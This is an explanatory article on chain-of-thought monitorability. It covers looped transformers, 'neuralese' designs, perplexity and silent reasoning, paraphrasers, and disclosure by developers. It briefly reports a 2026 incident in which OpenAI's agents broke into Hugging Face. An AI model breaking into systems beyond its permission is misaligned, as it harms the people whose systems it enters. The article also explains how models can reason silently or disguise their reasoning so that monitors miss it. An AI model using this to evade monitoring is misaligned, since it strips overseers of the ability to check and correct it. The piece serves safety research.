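Just before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, and that it made the model's thinking less visible. OpenAI disputed the report, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). The company told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was unintentional.

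An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, while a looped transformer sends the result back through some of the same layers before it writes the next token. A model that runs all of its 100 layers twice can carry out up to 200 steps in a row without writing anything. Developers can add more loops, so the number of layers no longer limits how much the model can do between tokens.

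A few loops do not make written reasoning unnecessary. Without any looping, a 1,000-token chain of thought allows the same model up to 100,000 steps in a row, so an extra 100 steps per token is a modest change. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in response to the report that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still depends on text for long reasoning. Safety researchers were more worried that OpenAI or a competitor would go on to build models with many more loops.

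A more radical design would pass the model's internal numbers from one token to the next, so the model could reason at length without putting its reasoning into words. AI researchers often call this "neuralese". Korbak and colleagues warned about such designs in 2025, and OpenAI says that Astra doesn't use one. Such a design could make incidents harder to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, said that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Without that text, they would have had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents did.

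OpenAI attributes the decline in Astra's monitorability to greater intelligence, not to its architecture or to direct training pressure on its reasoning. Critics doubt that intelligence fully explains the decline, because it was larger than the trend in earlier models would suggest. Both views allow for more than one cause. Outsiders can't decide between them without knowing how a version of Astra with the same training but no loops would have performed.

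Researchers have started to examine looped models directly. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes tests with monitors that see the reasoning, the actions or everything. Its score for interventions uses nearly the same correction for lucky guesses as OpenAI's, but leaves out the true negative rate. A monitor that flagged every run would therefore get a perfect score, so readers would also need the monitor's false positive rate to compare looped and ordinary models.

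### What OpenAI found in November

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that better pretraining and some architecture changes raise no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can raise controllability.

Their measure of pretraining is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model assigned the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

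exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ).

A model with lower perplexity predicts text better. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If it raises that probability to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

A plausible reason this makes models better at silent reasoning is that human writing often leaves out the working. A web page may say that 12.5% of 3,840 is 480 without showing the calculation. To predict "480" with confidence, a model has to remember the result or calculate it in its layers. Pretraining rewards both, over a vast amount of text. If this explanation is right, the improvement in no-CoT capability is a direct result of making models better at predicting text, and would be hard to avoid.

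On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presented further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the finished model's no-CoT capability. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released perplexity scores, and draganover calls on every leading developer to publish how these scores relate to no-CoT capability. A correlation across successive models can't by itself separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of other changes developers made. Perplexity could still serve as an early warning, since developers know it long before they can test the finished model for sabotage.

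Tomek Korbak reported that controllability rose over the course of Astra's reinforcement learning, which it had not done in previous models. Pachocki suggested one cause in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published shortly after Astra's release. Modern models mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they train from the text they leave alone. An agent that learns to word its messages carefully may apply the same skill to its reasoning.

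Training on model-generated text could have a similar effect. If the data contains chains of thought from earlier models, the new model learns the conventions of written reasoning before reinforcement learning has made its reasoning useful for solving problems. Anthropic gave a related explanation for why Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned its side tasks less often. This is only a possible mechanism. Wang and colleagues also present their two measures only as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

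### Why rewording can't reach unwritten reasoning

A paraphraser can't reword reasoning that a model does silently, just as it can't reword a hint that the model doesn't mention. But silent reasoning can leave larger pieces of work out of the text as no-CoT capability rises.

When a paraphraser works segment by segment, a model can reason in a code beyond a single segment only if the code survives rewording. The paraphraser does not limit looping, which happens between one token and the next. The numbers that a neuralese model carries forward would also bypass the paraphraser, as old results in a key-value cache would. Developers could delete these numbers after each segment, but the model would then lose any reasoning it had not put into words.

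Paraphrasing during training might even encourage a model to write less. Suppose a model solves a task 80% of the time when it writes out an important step and 78% of the time when it does the step silently, so training slightly favours writing. If a paraphraser garbles the written step in one attempt out of 20, and the model fails whenever that happens, its success rate with the written step falls to 76%, and training favours doing the step silently. The same paraphraser would not have this effect on a weaker model that could do the step silently only 30% of the time. The risk therefore grows with no-CoT capability. Developers could check for it by measuring no-CoT capability and the length of the reasoning before and after training with a paraphraser.

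They could check controllability at the same time, to see whether learning to write for a paraphraser also helps a model disguise its reasoning.

### What developers disclose and what else they can monitor

In September 2026, after the dispute about Astra, Redwood Research proposed that companies publish how their architectures affect monitorability. This would be useful because, in that dispute, outside researchers had to judge the risk from press reports of an unconfirmed technique and a brief figure for depth from OpenAI. A more informative disclosure would compare models of similar capability with and without the new architecture, measuring both their no-CoT capability and how well monitors perform on them. The company could do this without revealing exactly how the architecture works.

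Davies and Bearman also want companies to let outside researchers read the chains of thought to check the published scores. Some reporting may already be compulsory in Europe. Constantin writes that under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, companies file the monitorability report that researchers requested in 2025 with the EU's AI Office. A confidential filing would help regulators but would not let outside researchers compare companies.

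OpenAI has said it intends to use other evidence alongside reasoning text. It already monitors actions, and it reported in Astra's system card that it is investigating monitors that read activations, the numbers inside a model as it works. Such a monitor could in principle detect a decision that the model never writes down. Guan and colleagues designed their score to work for any kind of evidence, so developers could compare an activation monitor directly with one that reads text. OpenAI is also looking into training that encourages monitorability without teaching models to hide things.

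OpenAI says that its main protection against harmful behaviour in large public releases is the model's own alignment, meaning goals and values that make it behave well, with monitoring as a further layer. But some of the evidence that Astra is aligned comes from reading its chain of thought, so if the model leaves more out, both that evidence and the monitoring become weaker. OpenAI also says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not published a number for the limit.
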